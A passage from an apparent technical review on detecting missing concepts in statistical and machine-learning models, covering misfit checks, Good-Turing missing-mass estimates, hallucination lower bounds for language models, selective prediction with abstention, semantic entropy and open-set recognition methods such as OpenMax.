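The drug example follows the same arithmetic if a response counts as 1 and a failure as 0. For carriers, the true noise variance is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, and the squared gap between 0.95 and the prediction of 0.50 is 0.2025. These add up to 0.25, the variance of a fair coin flip. The gene therefore accounts for about four-fifths of what the model treats as noise.

Jiménez and colleagues demonstrate the problem with artificial data. The true curve oscillates rapidly on the left, where there is almost no noise, and is smooth on the right, where there is a lot. They trained an ensemble of ten networks that differed only in their random settings. On the left, the networks missed the shape of the curve in much the same way, so the ensemble overestimated the noise and estimated low epistemic uncertainty where its predictions were systematically wrong.

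With 500 training points, the average variance among the networks was 0.004, which is a typical spread of about 0.06, while the average bias was 0.10. The ensemble's variance was also too low, because all its members learned from the same dataset. When the researchers trained ten networks on each of 20 new datasets, the variance was 0.013. They found similar problems in data on New York taxi trips.

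They concede that for highly flexible models, such as many neural networks, the error from a limited hypothesis space vanishes in theory. The bias in their experiment comes from limited data and from *regularization*, any technique that keeps a network from fitting its training data too closely. The networks received the one input that mattered but had not yet learned the curve, so the experiment does not involve a missing concept.

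Their framework also defines noise relative to the inputs the model receives. The gene's effect therefore counts as noise, not bias, so even a complete estimate of epistemic uncertainty would leave it out. They recommend treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds on reducible uncertainty, and checking for bias separately with held-out data or expert knowledge. For the drug model, 0.00007 bits is a lower bound, but not a useful one. Held-out patients from the same hospital would respond at the predicted rate, so only expert knowledge could point to the gene.

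### When misfit reveals the gap

Suppose 90% of the patients in one hospital ward are carriers, perhaps because the ward serves a community in which the variant is common. In a second ward, 10% are carriers. The model has no record of the ward and predicts 0.50 for everyone. The actual response rates are 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86 in the first ward and 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.14 in the second.

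The model predicts about 100 responses in each ward of 200 patients, but 172 patients respond in the first ward and 28 in the second. If the model is right, the standard error of a ward's response rate is about 0.035, so both rates are about ten standard errors from the prediction. Exactly half the patients respond across the two wards combined, so the overall rate doesn't reveal the model's error.

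Statisticians call the formal version of this comparison a *posterior predictive check*. It has four steps:

1. Draw a response rate from those that the model still considers plausible.
2. Use that rate to simulate outcomes for the same number of patients in the same wards.
3. Calculate a summary of the simulated outcomes, such as the difference between the wards' response rates.
4. Repeat this many times and count how often the simulated summary is at least as extreme as the real one.

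Simulated differences between the wards would rarely exceed 0.10, while the real difference is 0.72. If the analyst had chosen the overall response rate as the summary, the check would have found nothing wrong. Unlike Bayes' rule, the check compares the model with the data rather than with other hypotheses, so it can show that every hypothesis is wrong.

In the terms of the logic of unawareness, the analyst learns from the check that the model lacks some factor, but not which one. The wards might differ in their carriers, but also in their nursing, in when patients take the drug, or in what doctors record as a response.

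Adding a column for the ward would remove the misfit, but the model would still lack the concept of a carrier. It would predict 86% for everyone in the first ward, including the one patient in ten who is not a carrier and whose actual chance is 5%.

### A robot that checks whether any hypothesis fits

In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) built a related check into a robot arm that learns what a person wants. The arm carries a cup from a shelf to a table. Its hypotheses are different weightings of three features: the efficiency of the movement, the cup's distance from the table and its distance from a laptop. If the person cares about something else, such as keeping the cup away from their own body, none of the weightings is right.

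In the robot's model, people tend to choose movements with a low cost. Under a given weighting, the probability of a movement is proportional to e^(−β × cost). When β is 0, the person moves at random, and when β is large, the person nearly always chooses the movement with the lowest cost. Earlier methods fixed β in advance. This robot estimates β together with the weighting, and the researchers call the estimated β *situational confidence*. If the most probable value of β is low for every weighting, none of the robot's hypotheses explains the person's behavior well.

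This gives the robot separate signals for the two conditions. If two weightings explained a movement equally well, the robot would divide its probability between them and β would stay high. When the relevant feature is missing, the probability spreads over all the weightings and β is low.

Twelve people guided the robot arm by hand. When they tried to avoid the laptop, which was on the robot's list of features, ten of the twelve demonstrations led to the right weighting with high confidence. But when they tried to keep the cup away from their bodies, which was not on the list, the robot had low confidence in every weighting.

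The signal failed when a known feature happened to vary with the missing one. When the person started in a different place, some movements that kept the cup away from the person also kept it away from the laptop. The robot then became confident that the person cared about the laptop.

The robot also had trouble with a feature that was on the list, keeping the cup close to the table. Lowering the cup at once was best by the robot's measure, but most people lowered it gradually. A single demonstration therefore looked noisy and did not clearly identify the right weighting, although all twelve together did.

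The researchers also tested corrections, in which a person pushes the arm while it is moving. The robot works out how the push changed its features and then calculates the smallest push that would have had the same effect. If the actual push was much larger, this suggests the person was trying to change something else. For example, someone who pushes the arm mostly sideways may lower the cup slightly, but probably wasn't trying to lower it.

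In another study, twelve new participants corrected either the cup's height above the table or its angle, which was supposed to be upright. In half of the tasks, the feature they were correcting was not on the robot's list. A standard learning method then tended to wrongly change the weights of features that were on the list. The method that estimated β did not learn the missing feature either, but it made significantly smaller errors on these tasks. When the relevant feature was on the list, there was no significant difference between the two methods.

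A low β can also mean that the person is erratic. β measures how consistently someone's movements follow the robot's cost function, so a clumsy person and a person with an unlisted goal can produce the same value. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot separate a gap in the hypotheses from a faulty model of how people behave. The method can also misclassify a gap as slight noise when one of the wrong hypotheses nearly fits. This becomes more likely as the number of hypotheses grows, because one of them will usually explain any single movement.

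More varied demonstrations would help, since a wrong hypothesis is less likely to explain all of them. Repetition could also help, as a second course of treatment could, because an erratic person's pushes would vary between attempts, while someone who wanted the cup upright would keep making the same kind of correction.

### What a check needs

Such checks need observed behavior or outcomes to compare with the model's predictions. The hospital can compare wards only after the patients have taken the drug. A new patient has no outcome yet, and the model's prediction of 0.50 looks the same as it did before.

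The comparison also requires groups that differ in the missing factor. If 55% of the patients in one ward were carriers and 45% in the other, the response rates would be 0.545 and 0.455. With 200 patients per ward, each rate would be only 1.3 standard errors from the prediction, and reaching three would take about 1,100 patients per ward. If both wards had the same share of carriers, no number of patients would be enough. An analyst can try many groupings, but among 1,000 arbitrary ones, two or three will typically differ from the prediction by more than three standard errors by chance. Anyone who designs a test for missing concepts therefore has to make sure that the concept has a detectable effect on the data.

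Sometimes another person's decisions can separate cases that look identical to a model. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) tests whether physicians use information that is missing from the record. The method pairs patients whose recorded features are identical and swaps the physicians' decisions about whether to hospitalize them. If the physicians used no information beyond the record, a swap would be as likely to improve the match between decisions and outcomes as to worsen it. In 1,000 such pairs, 42 swaps made the match worse and only 2 made it better, a difference that would occur by chance less than one time in 1,000. The physicians' decisions therefore reflected something about the patients that no model limited to those features could use, although the test does not identify what it was.

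## How much probability should go to kinds never seen before?

Karni and Vierø's theory lets an agent reserve some probability for an outcome that nobody has imagined, but does not specify how much. When past observations fall into distinct kinds, statisticians can estimate the amount from them. They call it the *missing mass*, the probability that the next observation is of a kind not seen so far.

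### The Good-Turing estimate

The usual method, the *Good-Turing estimate*, dates from the 1940s, when Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked on the problem at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking center. It is the number of kinds that have occurred exactly once, divided by the number of observations (Favaro and Naulet, 2023, *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem*). Suppose doctors have recorded 1,000 cases of side effects from a new drug, and 60 kinds of side effect have occurred exactly once. The chance that the next case will be of a new kind is about 60/1,000, or 6%.

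To see why, we can remove one of the 1,000 reports and check whether its kind appears among the other 999. It will be missing only if that report was the only example of its kind. This was true of sixty reports, so each of them would have looked new to someone who had seen all the others.

The algebra gives the same result. If a kind has probability p, the chance that it is still unseen after n observations is (1 − p)ⁿ, so it contributes p(1 − p)ⁿ to the expected missing mass. The chance that it has occurred exactly once is np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, and dividing by n gives its contribution to the expected estimate, p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. These contributions differ only by a factor of 1 − p. For rare kinds that factor is close to 1, and after many observations common kinds add almost nothing to either sum. The derivation requires no assumptions about how many kinds there are or how probable each is.

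Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, restate a bound on the estimate's error. With N independent observations, the estimate is within

1/N + 2.42 √(ln(4/γ)/N)

of the true missing mass with a probability of at least 1 − γ. At 95% confidence, γ is 0.05, and the bound is about 16 percentage points for 1,000 observations and 1.6 for 100,000. For the side effects, that guarantees only that the missing mass is somewhere between 0 and 22%. The bound has to cover every possible distribution, though, and the error is usually much smaller. If m₁ kinds have occurred once and m₂ have occurred twice, the standard error is roughly √(m₁ + 2m₂)/n. With 20 kinds seen twice, that comes to one percentage point.

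Small probabilities are harder to estimate. Favaro and Naulet prove that no estimator can keep its *relative* error small for every distribution. Suppose one side effect accounts for nearly all reports, and the only other one has a probability of either one in a million or one in a billion. In both cases, a thousand reports will almost certainly show only the common one, so nobody can work out from the reports which probability is right. An analyst who cares about the difference, say because the rare side effect is fatal, has to assume something about how quickly the probabilities of rarer kinds fall off.

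The estimate also does not show how many kinds remain unseen. A missing mass of 6% could be a hundred kinds at 0.06% each or ten thousand at 0.0006% each.

### A floor on errors in language models

The same count sets a lower limit on how often some language models make things up. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) considers "factoids", plausible statements whose truth nobody could work out from other statements. One example is a post about who ate a tuna sandwich, where, and why. A model that has learned how often people write such posts will generate new ones, nearly all of them false.

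The argument starts from calibration, which Kalai and Vempala adapt to generated text. If they group factoids by the probability that the model gives them, each group should come up about as often in the model's output as in real text. A calibrated model therefore has to give unseen factoids roughly the probability they really have, which is the missing mass. But it has no way to tell the true unseen factoids from the false ones, and the false ones are far more numerous, so almost all of that probability goes to falsehoods. With a probability of at least 99%, the share of false factoids in the model's output is at least

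(share of training facts that appear exactly once) − (miscalibration) − 300 × (number of facts ÷ number of possible falsehoods) − 7/√n,

where n is the number of training documents. If half of all posts about lunch describe something that no other post mentions, about half of the lunches that a calibrated model describes will be invented.

The theorem assumes an unchanging world and training documents drawn independently from it. Each document contains at most one factoid, and every factoid in the training text is true. False factoids greatly outnumber true ones, and after training, no unseen factoid stands out as more probable than the rest. The model generates text without prompts. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that relaxing these assumptions, for example by allowing several facts in one document, might lower the minimum rate of falsehoods. Under the assumptions, though, the minimum can't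 be raised much. They describe a nearly calibrated model that memorizes the training facts, spreads the estimated missing mass evenly over everything else, and produces falsehoods at no more than the predicted rate.

The floor differs by type of fact. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to invent references, because most books and articles appear many times in a large body of text. When models do invent them, the cause may be something else, such as limited capacity. For other types of fact, collecting more text may not remove the floor, because in many datasets a constant fraction of items appears only once, however large the dataset grows.

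Kalai and colleagues extend the result to questions and to the answer "I don't know". Their *singleton rate* is the number of questions that appear in the training data with an answer exactly once, divided by the number of training examples. They assume that each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of the others, like a birthday. The training data contain no errors, and the questions put to the model later come from the same distribution. With a probability of at least 99%, the model's error rate is then at least

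singleton rate − 2/(smallest number of wrong answers to any question) − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where N is the number of training examples and δ measures miscalibration. A birthday has 364 wrong answers. If the singleton rate is 20% and N is 100 million, a calibrated model will be wrong at least 18% of the time, and there is a calibrated model that is wrong only about 20% of the time. With a million examples, the guaranteed minimum falls to about 8%.

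Abstention changes the result because training examples that answer "I don't know" don't count toward the singleton rate, and the missing mass shrinks to the probability that a question is unseen and gets a real answer. Suppose 10% of questions are absent from the training data, and people answer 80% of those and say "I don't know" to the rest. A calibrated model copies those proportions, so it abstains on 2% of all questions and guesses on 8%, nearly always wrongly.

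A model that abstained on the whole 10% would make none of those errors. It would also say "I don't know" more often than people do, so δ would be 8% and the floor would be zero. Kalai and colleagues therefore argue that hallucinations are inevitable only for *base models*, which are trained only to predict text. Further training can make a model abstain more and leave it less calibrated, although tests are usually graded in a way that rewards guessing. GPT-4, for instance, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterward.

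To abstain on the right questions, a model must recognize which ones it has not seen. The theorem doesn't address whether real models can do this. It also concerns facts rather than concepts, since a person whose birthday the model invents is an unknown member of a known kind.

### How people fill the catch-all

People without such a count tend to give the catch-all too little probability. In 1978, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published an experiment with a *fault tree*, a diagram that sorts the ways a system can fail into branches (described in *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980). Their tree showed why a car might not start. One group of students saw six branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) plus "all other problems". Two other groups saw trees with three of the six branches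 removed. Everyone estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch they could see.

If people had allowed fully for the removed branches, the share they assigned to "all other problems" would have risen by as much as the first group had assigned to those branches. It rose by much less. The researchers found the same pattern among professional mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience on average.

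| Who saw the shortened tree | Branches removed | "Other" in the full tree | "Other" in the shortened tree | What "other" should have been |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The figures suggest that the mechanics were more sensitive to missing branches than the students, though Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive. Among students, the first three missing branches had accounted for 39 percentage points, and "other" rose by 6, about a sixth of that. Among mechanics, the same branches had accounted for 38 points, and "other" rose by 15.5, about two-fifths. The groups were small, so the exact fractions are uncertain. A second study found the same effect, and people who saw a shortened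 tree also thought starting failures less likely overall.

Slovic and colleagues attribute the shortfall to *availability*, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested this against two other explanations, ambiguity and credibility. Ambiguity would matter if people filed the same cause under different branches. Someone who sees no ignition branch might put a bad wire under "battery", and the total for "other" would then be low even if they had forgotten nothing. Credibility would matter if people trusted whoever drew the diagram to have included the main causes. That trust would be partly reasonable, because the instructions warned that the list probably didn't cover everything but not that three major branches were gone.

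Mechanics know what an ignition system is, and most of the students presumably did too, so a reminder would have been enough. The experiment therefore shows how little probability people leave for causes they could have named, but it doesn't measure how much they leave for causes they have no concept of.

### Where the estimate stops working

Instead of relying on such guesses, a garage could log the cause of every starting failure and apply the Good-Turing estimate to the log. The estimate would hold only while the garage kept seeing the same mix of cars. If it began to service electric cars, the old log would be little help in estimating the chance of a new kind of fault.

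When an AI system learns from its own output, the mix of what it produces keeps changing. Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, model a system that generates candidate discoveries, checks them, keeps those that pass and retrains on them. They show that the Good-Turing estimate from one batch measures only how varied the current output is. Suppose the system has already made a million discoveries and now only reproduces them at random, each with equal probability. A batch of 1,000 would contain almost no repeats, so the estimate would be close to 100%, although the chance of a real discovery is zero. Conversely, a system that has narrowed to a few outputs will repeat itself within every batch and get an estimate near zero, however much remains to be found.

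The estimate also depends on someone recognizing a new item as new. Suppose the side-effect form offers 20 headings and no space for comments. Doctors would record an unfamiliar rash as "rash" and an unfamiliar tremor as "tremor". The 60 kinds that had occurred once would fall under familiar headings, and the estimate would drop from 6% to zero with no change in the patients. If doctors instead treated every difference in timing and severity as a separate kind, nearly every report would be unique and the estimate would approach 100%. Because the estimate depends on the observer's categories, an observer who lacks a concept will also miscount the cases that involve it.

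Even a correct estimate applies to the population, not to any one case. If nothing else distinguishes them, the next patient with a side effect and the one after each have a 6% chance of showing a new kind. A constant score of 6% has an AUROC of 0.5 for picking out the new kinds. Similarly, Kalai and colleagues' lower bound of 18% on wrong birthdays doesn't identify which ones are wrong.

The count cannot detect the gene in the drug example. Both outcomes have occurred thousands of times, so the estimated chance of a new one is zero. An analyst could instead count combinations of age, weight, diagnosis and dose, but that count would be the same whether or not the gene mattered. Favaro and Naulet mention that geneticists use the missing mass to estimate how many unseen variants they would find by sequencing more people. They can do this because sequencing records each variant as a separate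 kind, which the hospital's records do not.

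## Does refusing low-confidence answers catch cases outside the known options?

A model can avoid some errors by declining to answer when its confidence is low, which researchers call *selective prediction*. This helps with missing concepts only if the model's confidence is low when a concept is missing.

In 1970, C. K. Chow published the usual rule for when to refuse. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right answer and c for a refusal. If the top answer has a probability p of being right, answering has an expected penalty of 1 − p, so the system should answer only when 1 − p is at most c, which means p is at least 1 − c. If the penalty for a refusal is a fifth of that for an error, c is 0.2 and the system should answer only when p is at least 0.8.

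Raising the threshold lowers the error rate among the answers but also lowers *coverage*, the share of inputs that get an answer. Suppose a classifier labels 100 images, 60 with a confidence of 0.95, 30 with 0.7 and 10 with 0.4, and is calibrated at each level.

| Images answered | Coverage | Wrong answers | Error rate among answers | Total cost at c = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 18 | 18% | 18 |
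| Confidence 0.7 or more | 90% | 12 | 13% | 14 |
| Confidence 0.95 | 60% | 3 | 5% | 11 |

Chow's threshold of 0.8 selects the last row, which has the lowest cost. Some users would rather set a maximum error rate or a minimum coverage than assign a cost to refusals. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) proves that the best rule for them is also to rank the inputs by their chance of error and refuse those above a cutoff.

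All of this requires the right value of p. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) warns that Chow's rule is not appropriate when the confidence scores are inexact estimates from data. Even when the scores are calibrated, a missing factor can lead to errors that the rule doesn't catch. In the version of the drug example where 98% of patients carry the gene variant, the model gives everyone a 0.93 chance of responding. With c at 0.2, it predicts a response for every patient. These predictions are right for 93% of patients, as intended, but wrong for 95% of the non-carriers.

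### What the guarantees cover

Instead of trusting the model's probabilities, an engineer can set the threshold by testing. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, start with a set of questions whose answers they know and K candidate thresholds. For each threshold, they count the n questions that the model would have answered and work out the share it got wrong. They then add a margin for sampling error, which in the simpler of their two versions is

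√(ln(K/δ)/(2n)).

The method selects the threshold with the highest coverage among those whose observed error rate plus a margin stays within the target. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true error rate among future accepted answers is also within the target. Suppose that 6% of 1,000 accepted answers are wrong, the target is 10% and δ is 5%. With one candidate threshold, the margin is 3.9 percentage points, so the total is 9.9% and the threshold passes. With 50 candidates, the margin is 5.9 points, so the total is 11.9% and the threshold fails.

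*Conformal prediction* gives a list of answers instead of a single answer or a refusal. In the common "split" version, an engineer records the probability the model assigned to the true answer in each test case, then picks a cutoff that about 90% of those probabilities reach. For a new input, the list contains every answer whose probability reaches the cutoff. The true answer will be on the list at least 90% of the time.

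Both guarantees assume *exchangeability*, which roughly means that the test cases and the new cases come from the same source in random order. A new class breaks this assumption. The conformal list contains only known labels, so if a tenth of new inputs belong to an unseen class, at least a tenth of the lists will miss the true answer. Similarly, if a threshold keeps the error rate at 5% for known classes, but a tenth of the accepted inputs come from an unseen class, the error rate rises to 0.9 × 5% + 10% = 14.5%. Including unseen classes in the test cases, in the right proportion, would restore the threshold's guarantee, but only as an average over all answers.

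### When high confidence is the wrong signal

Suppose an image classifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.97, but half of the inputs like this one come from a class that was not in its training data. If the input belongs to a known class, "cat" is right 97% of the time. Otherwise it is always wrong, so the true chance of being right is 0.5 × 0.97 = 0.485. If the loss from refusing, c, is 0.2, the system answers because 0.97 is above 1 − c = 0.8. The expected loss from answering is 0.515, compared with 0.2 for refusing. Chow's rule would refuse if p were 0.485, but the classifier does not output that number. *Rethinking the Uncertainty* (Beigi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example, in which a network trained only on cats and dogs confidently labels a bird as one of them.

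Narasimhan, Menon and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, trace the problem to the requirement that probabilities over known classes sum to one. In effect, the classifier divides each class's true probability by the total for all known classes, so its confidence can be higher when an unseen class is more likely. For example, suppose two images each have a 0.485 chance of showing a cat. The first certainly shows some known animal, so the classifier's confidence in "cat" is 0.485. The second has a 0.5 chance of showing an unseen animal, so the confidence is 0.485/0.5, or 0.97. A system with a threshold of 0.8 refuses the first image and answers on the second.

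In another example, all the known classes are equally likely. With ten of them, the top probability is 0.1 whether the chance of an unseen class is 1% or 99%, so no confidence threshold can separate the two cases.

### Scoring the two risks separately

The repair is to estimate two quantities: p, the confidence among the known classes, and u, the chance that the input lies outside them. The chance of being right is (1 − u)p, so the system should refuse when this is below 1 − c. Rearranging gives the condition

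(1 − p) + (1 − c) × u/(1 − u) > c.

The first term is the chance of error among the known options, and the second grows with the odds that the input lies outside them. For the cat image, the sum is 0.03 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.83, far above 0.2. At a confidence of 0.97, the system should refuse when u exceeds about 0.175.

Narasimhan and colleagues derive a more general rule of this form, with separate penalties for refusing a known input and accepting an outside one. If there is no penalty for accepting outside inputs, their rule reduces to Chow's. For a closely related problem, Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024) also prove in *SCOD* that the best rule uses a weighted sum of two such scores.

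The sum is enough to decide whether to refuse, but it doesn't show why. With c at 0.2, an image with p = 0.75 and u = 0 has a sum of 0.25, and so does one with p = 1 and u = 0.24. The first image is hard to place among the known classes, while the second may need a new class. A system has to report the two terms separately to show this difference.

Estimating u is the hard part. Franc, Paplham and Prusa prove that, without assumptions about the data, no algorithm can reliably learn a nearly optimal rule from known-class examples alone. Those examples would be the same whatever outside inputs turned up later, just as the patient records were the same in the worlds with and without the gene. An engineer therefore has to assume that outside inputs look unusual in a particular way, or collect unlabeled inputs from real use that include some outside inputs.

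Narasimhan and colleagues tried both approaches on image classifiers. They measured the average penalty for accepted answers across refusal rates, counting an accepted outside image three times as heavily as an ordinary error. In one test, the classifier could choose among 100 classes of everyday objects, and the outside images showed house numbers. The average penalty was 0.318 when refusals were based on confidence alone and 0.204 with the two-score rule.

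With a classifier for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large photo collection, the rule beat plain confidence on five of eight sets of outside images and did worse on the other three. With a different method of estimating u, it did worse than plain confidence on all eight.

The unlabeled inputs also helped mainly when they were the same kind of outside images as those used in testing. In that case, the method that learned from them scored best on five of seven test sets. When the kinds differed, the versions that had learned only from known classes often did better.

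### Good at one task and bad at the other

Many detectors use the model's uncertainty to flag inputs from outside the training distribution. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that these detectors conflate the model being unsure about an input with the input being outside that distribution. Other detectors measure how unusual the network's internal representation of an input is, and these tend to be worse at catching ordinary mistakes.

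*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) compares methods from four research fields on ordinary test images, corrupted images, unfamiliar subtypes of known classes and entirely new classes. No method beat plain confidence across the whole range. One detector measured how far an image's internal features lay from those of the training images. On ordinary images from a 100-class collection, the error rate among accepted answers, averaged over all thresholds, was 2.1% with this detector and 1.4% with plain confidence. With images from ten new classes added, the detector did better, at 21.9% against 23.8%. On wildlife photographs, it did worse at both tasks.

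Jaeger and colleagues also checked whether measures of epistemic uncertainty did best on new classes, where a model's lack of knowledge should matter most. These measures did not, and the researchers concluded that their experiments could not distinguish the types of uncertainty.

*From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate threshold for each of the two scores. The first checks whether the input belongs to a known class, and the second checks whether the label is reliable. The method was tested with the same 100 classes and two groups of outside images. For images very unlike the known classes, such as handwritten digits and textures, adding the best second score reduced the average error rate from 36.8% to 31.3%. For images of similar objects from other classes, the rate fell only from 20.3% to 19.6%. The thresholds were chosen to give the best results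 on the test images themselves, so adding a second score could not have increased the error rate.

In a more realistic test, the researchers chose the thresholds on one kind of outside image and tested them on another. They scored the results with F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and rewards accepting right answers while penalizing accepting wrong ones. Two thresholds scored 26.0, compared with 24.4 for confidence alone and 24.9 for the detector alone. The ideal pair would have scored 31.9, so much of the possible gain depended on knowing what the outside images would look like. The researchers also retested the weighted sum from Narasimhan and colleagues. On the 100-class task, its average error rate was at most 3% lower, in relative terms, than that of confidence alone.

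Checking for unusual features as well as low confidence can still help tell right answers from wrong ones when the true class is a known one. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, combined confidence with a measure of how typical an image's features are of the predicted class. The combination ranked right answers above wrong ones at least as well as confidence alone in 382 of 385 test conditions, though the improvement was often small.

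Two scores would not help the drug model, because the non-carriers' records look like everyone else's.

### Spread among a language model's answers

A language model has no fixed list of classes, but the usual ways of measuring its confidence still depend on the answers it produces. The simplest is to ask the same question several times and count how often the most common answer comes up. *Semantic entropy*, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, refines this in three steps:

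1. Sample several answers to the question. The researchers used ten.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, according to a second language model. "Paris" and "It's Paris" form one group when the question asks for the capital of France.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, rescale the totals to sum to one, and calculate the entropy over the groups. If the probabilities are not available, the share of answers in each group can replace them.

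One of their questions is about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. A model sometimes gave the correct protein variant and sometimes a similar, incorrect one. The semantic entropy would be 0.97 bits if six of ten equally weighted answers named one variant and four named the other, and zero if all ten named the same variant.

Across 30 combinations of tasks and models from 2023, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy that treats different wordings as different answers. A form of stated confidence reached 0.698. In that method, the model is given a list of its own sampled answers and judges whether the most probable one is true, so it too works with answers the model could already produce.

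Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect only answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning they change with the random seed. They exclude errors that a model repeats consistently, such as misconceptions from its training data, because these have a different cause and need separate treatment. Semantic entropy cannot reveal these errors, since ten copies of a wrong answer have the same entropy as ten copies of a right one. A missing concept could cause either kind of error. The model might guess differently each time, or it might always substitute the nearest concept it has, as can happen when a text redefines a familiar word.

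Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, found many consistent errors in four small models. One of them, Qwen3 4B, had near-zero semantic entropy on a large share of trivia questions, some of which it answered correctly and others incorrectly. When Ministral 8B answered biomedical questions, no entropy threshold brought the error rate below 15% unless the system refused nearly all of them.

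The researchers then trained a simple classifier, or *probe*, to predict from the model's internal state whether its answer would be right. On trivia questions, the probe did better than semantic entropy for Qwen (AUROC 0.888 against 0.844) but worse for Llama 3.2 3B (0.813 against 0.884). Combining the two generally worked better than entropy alone, though not reliably on the hardest medical questions. However, the probe learned from right and wrong answers of every kind, so it predicts errors in general, not missing concepts specifically. Farquhar and colleagues had found that a similar classifier did worse on questions from a different dataset than the one it was trained on.

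### Guarantees for language models

Conformal methods for open-ended questions often build their lists of possible answers by sampling from the model. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that this assumes the true answer is among the samples. If a model never produces the right answer to 30% of the test questions, no such method can guarantee that its lists contain the right answer more than about 70% of the time.

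Their alternative is to let the model refuse to answer. They set a threshold so that the model answers a chosen share of questions, then use Bayes' rule, with a small correction for sample size, to calculate a lower limit on how often those answers are right. For example, suppose a model would get 60% of all questions right. If it answers 70% of them, and these include 95% of the ones it would get right, then 81% of its answers are right (0.95 × 0.60/0.70).

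To improve the ranking, one method adjusts the model's confidence according to how strongly the layers that store facts influence its internal state. On average across six datasets, 75.0% of the answers were right.

Dong and Shinnou tested their thresholds on seven language models and kept error rates within the chosen targets. Their method certifies no threshold when too many wrong answers have low uncertainty scores. For example, suppose a third of a model's answers have zero entropy and 12% of those are wrong. Even the strictest threshold that allows any answers would then have a 12% error rate, so the method normally couldn't certify a threshold for a 5% target.

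A system can also meet a 5% error target while getting every question that involves a missing concept wrong. If ten of its 1,000 accepted answers are to such questions, and those ten and 40 others are wrong, the error rate is 5%.

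## What do classifiers detect when they reject an unseen class?

The two-score rule for refusing needs an estimate of how likely an input is to lie outside the known classes. In *open-set recognition*, a classifier has to label images from the classes it trained on and reject images from classes absent in training. This task suits the question of missing concepts because the researcher decides which classes to leave out.

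### Open space

*A Survey on Open Set Recognition* (2021) credits the computer vision researcher Walter Scheirer and his colleagues with the first formal definition of the task. It starts from *open space*, the region far from every training example. Bendale and Boult (2014), in *Towards Open World Recognition*, draw a ball of fixed radius around each training example and one very large ball around them all. Open space is whatever the small balls leave uncovered. The *open-space risk* of a class is then

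(amount of open space that the classifier assigns to the class) ÷ (all the space that it assigns to the class).

Suppose an image were a single number between 0 and 25, and the training images of cats filled the range from 5 to 7. A classifier that labels everything above 5 as a cat covers 20 units, 18 of which are open space, so its open-space risk is 18/20, or 0.9. A classifier that stops at 7 has a risk of zero, but so does one that accepts only the training images and would reject almost every new cat. The goal is therefore to minimize a weighted sum of open-space risk and ordinary classification error.

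Scheirer's group first tried adding a second boundary parallel to the usual one, so that each class occupied a slab of the space instead of everything on one side. In more than one dimension, the slab is still unbounded in the other directions, so some open-space risk remains.

The definition depends on distance but doesn't specify the space in which to measure it. A cat on snow may be far from every training cat in pixel space, while a dog may be very close to a training cat in a network's internal feature space.

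### OpenMax

The first well-known method for deep networks was OpenMax, which Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, built on the network's raw scores. A classifier normally produces one such score, called a *logit*, for each known class. The *softmax* function raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total, which forces the resulting probabilities to sum to one. OpenMax adds an output for "unknown" in five steps:

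1. For each class, average the logits of the training images that the network classified correctly. The average captures a pattern across all the classes. Pictures of great white sharks, for example, also tend to get high scores for other sharks and for whales.
2. Measure how far those images lie from the average, and fit a Weibull distribution, a standard curve for extreme values, to the 20 largest distances. The curve describes how far a real member of the class can stray.
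3. For a new image, measure the distance to the averages of the ten highest-scoring classes. The fitted curves turn each distance into a probability that the image is an outlier for that class.
4. Reduce each of those ten logits according to that probability, with smaller cuts for lower-ranked classes, and move the amount removed to a logit for "unknown".
5. Apply softmax to all the logits, including the new one. Reject the image if "unknown" comes out on top or if the highest probability is below a threshold.

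Suppose a three-class network gives an image a logit of 10 for "cat" and 0 for the other two classes. Softmax gives "cat" a probability of 99.99%. If the image is far from the average cat, OpenMax might move 60% of the "cat" logit to "unknown", leaving 4 for "cat" and 6 for "unknown". The probabilities then become 12% for "cat" and 88% for "unknown".

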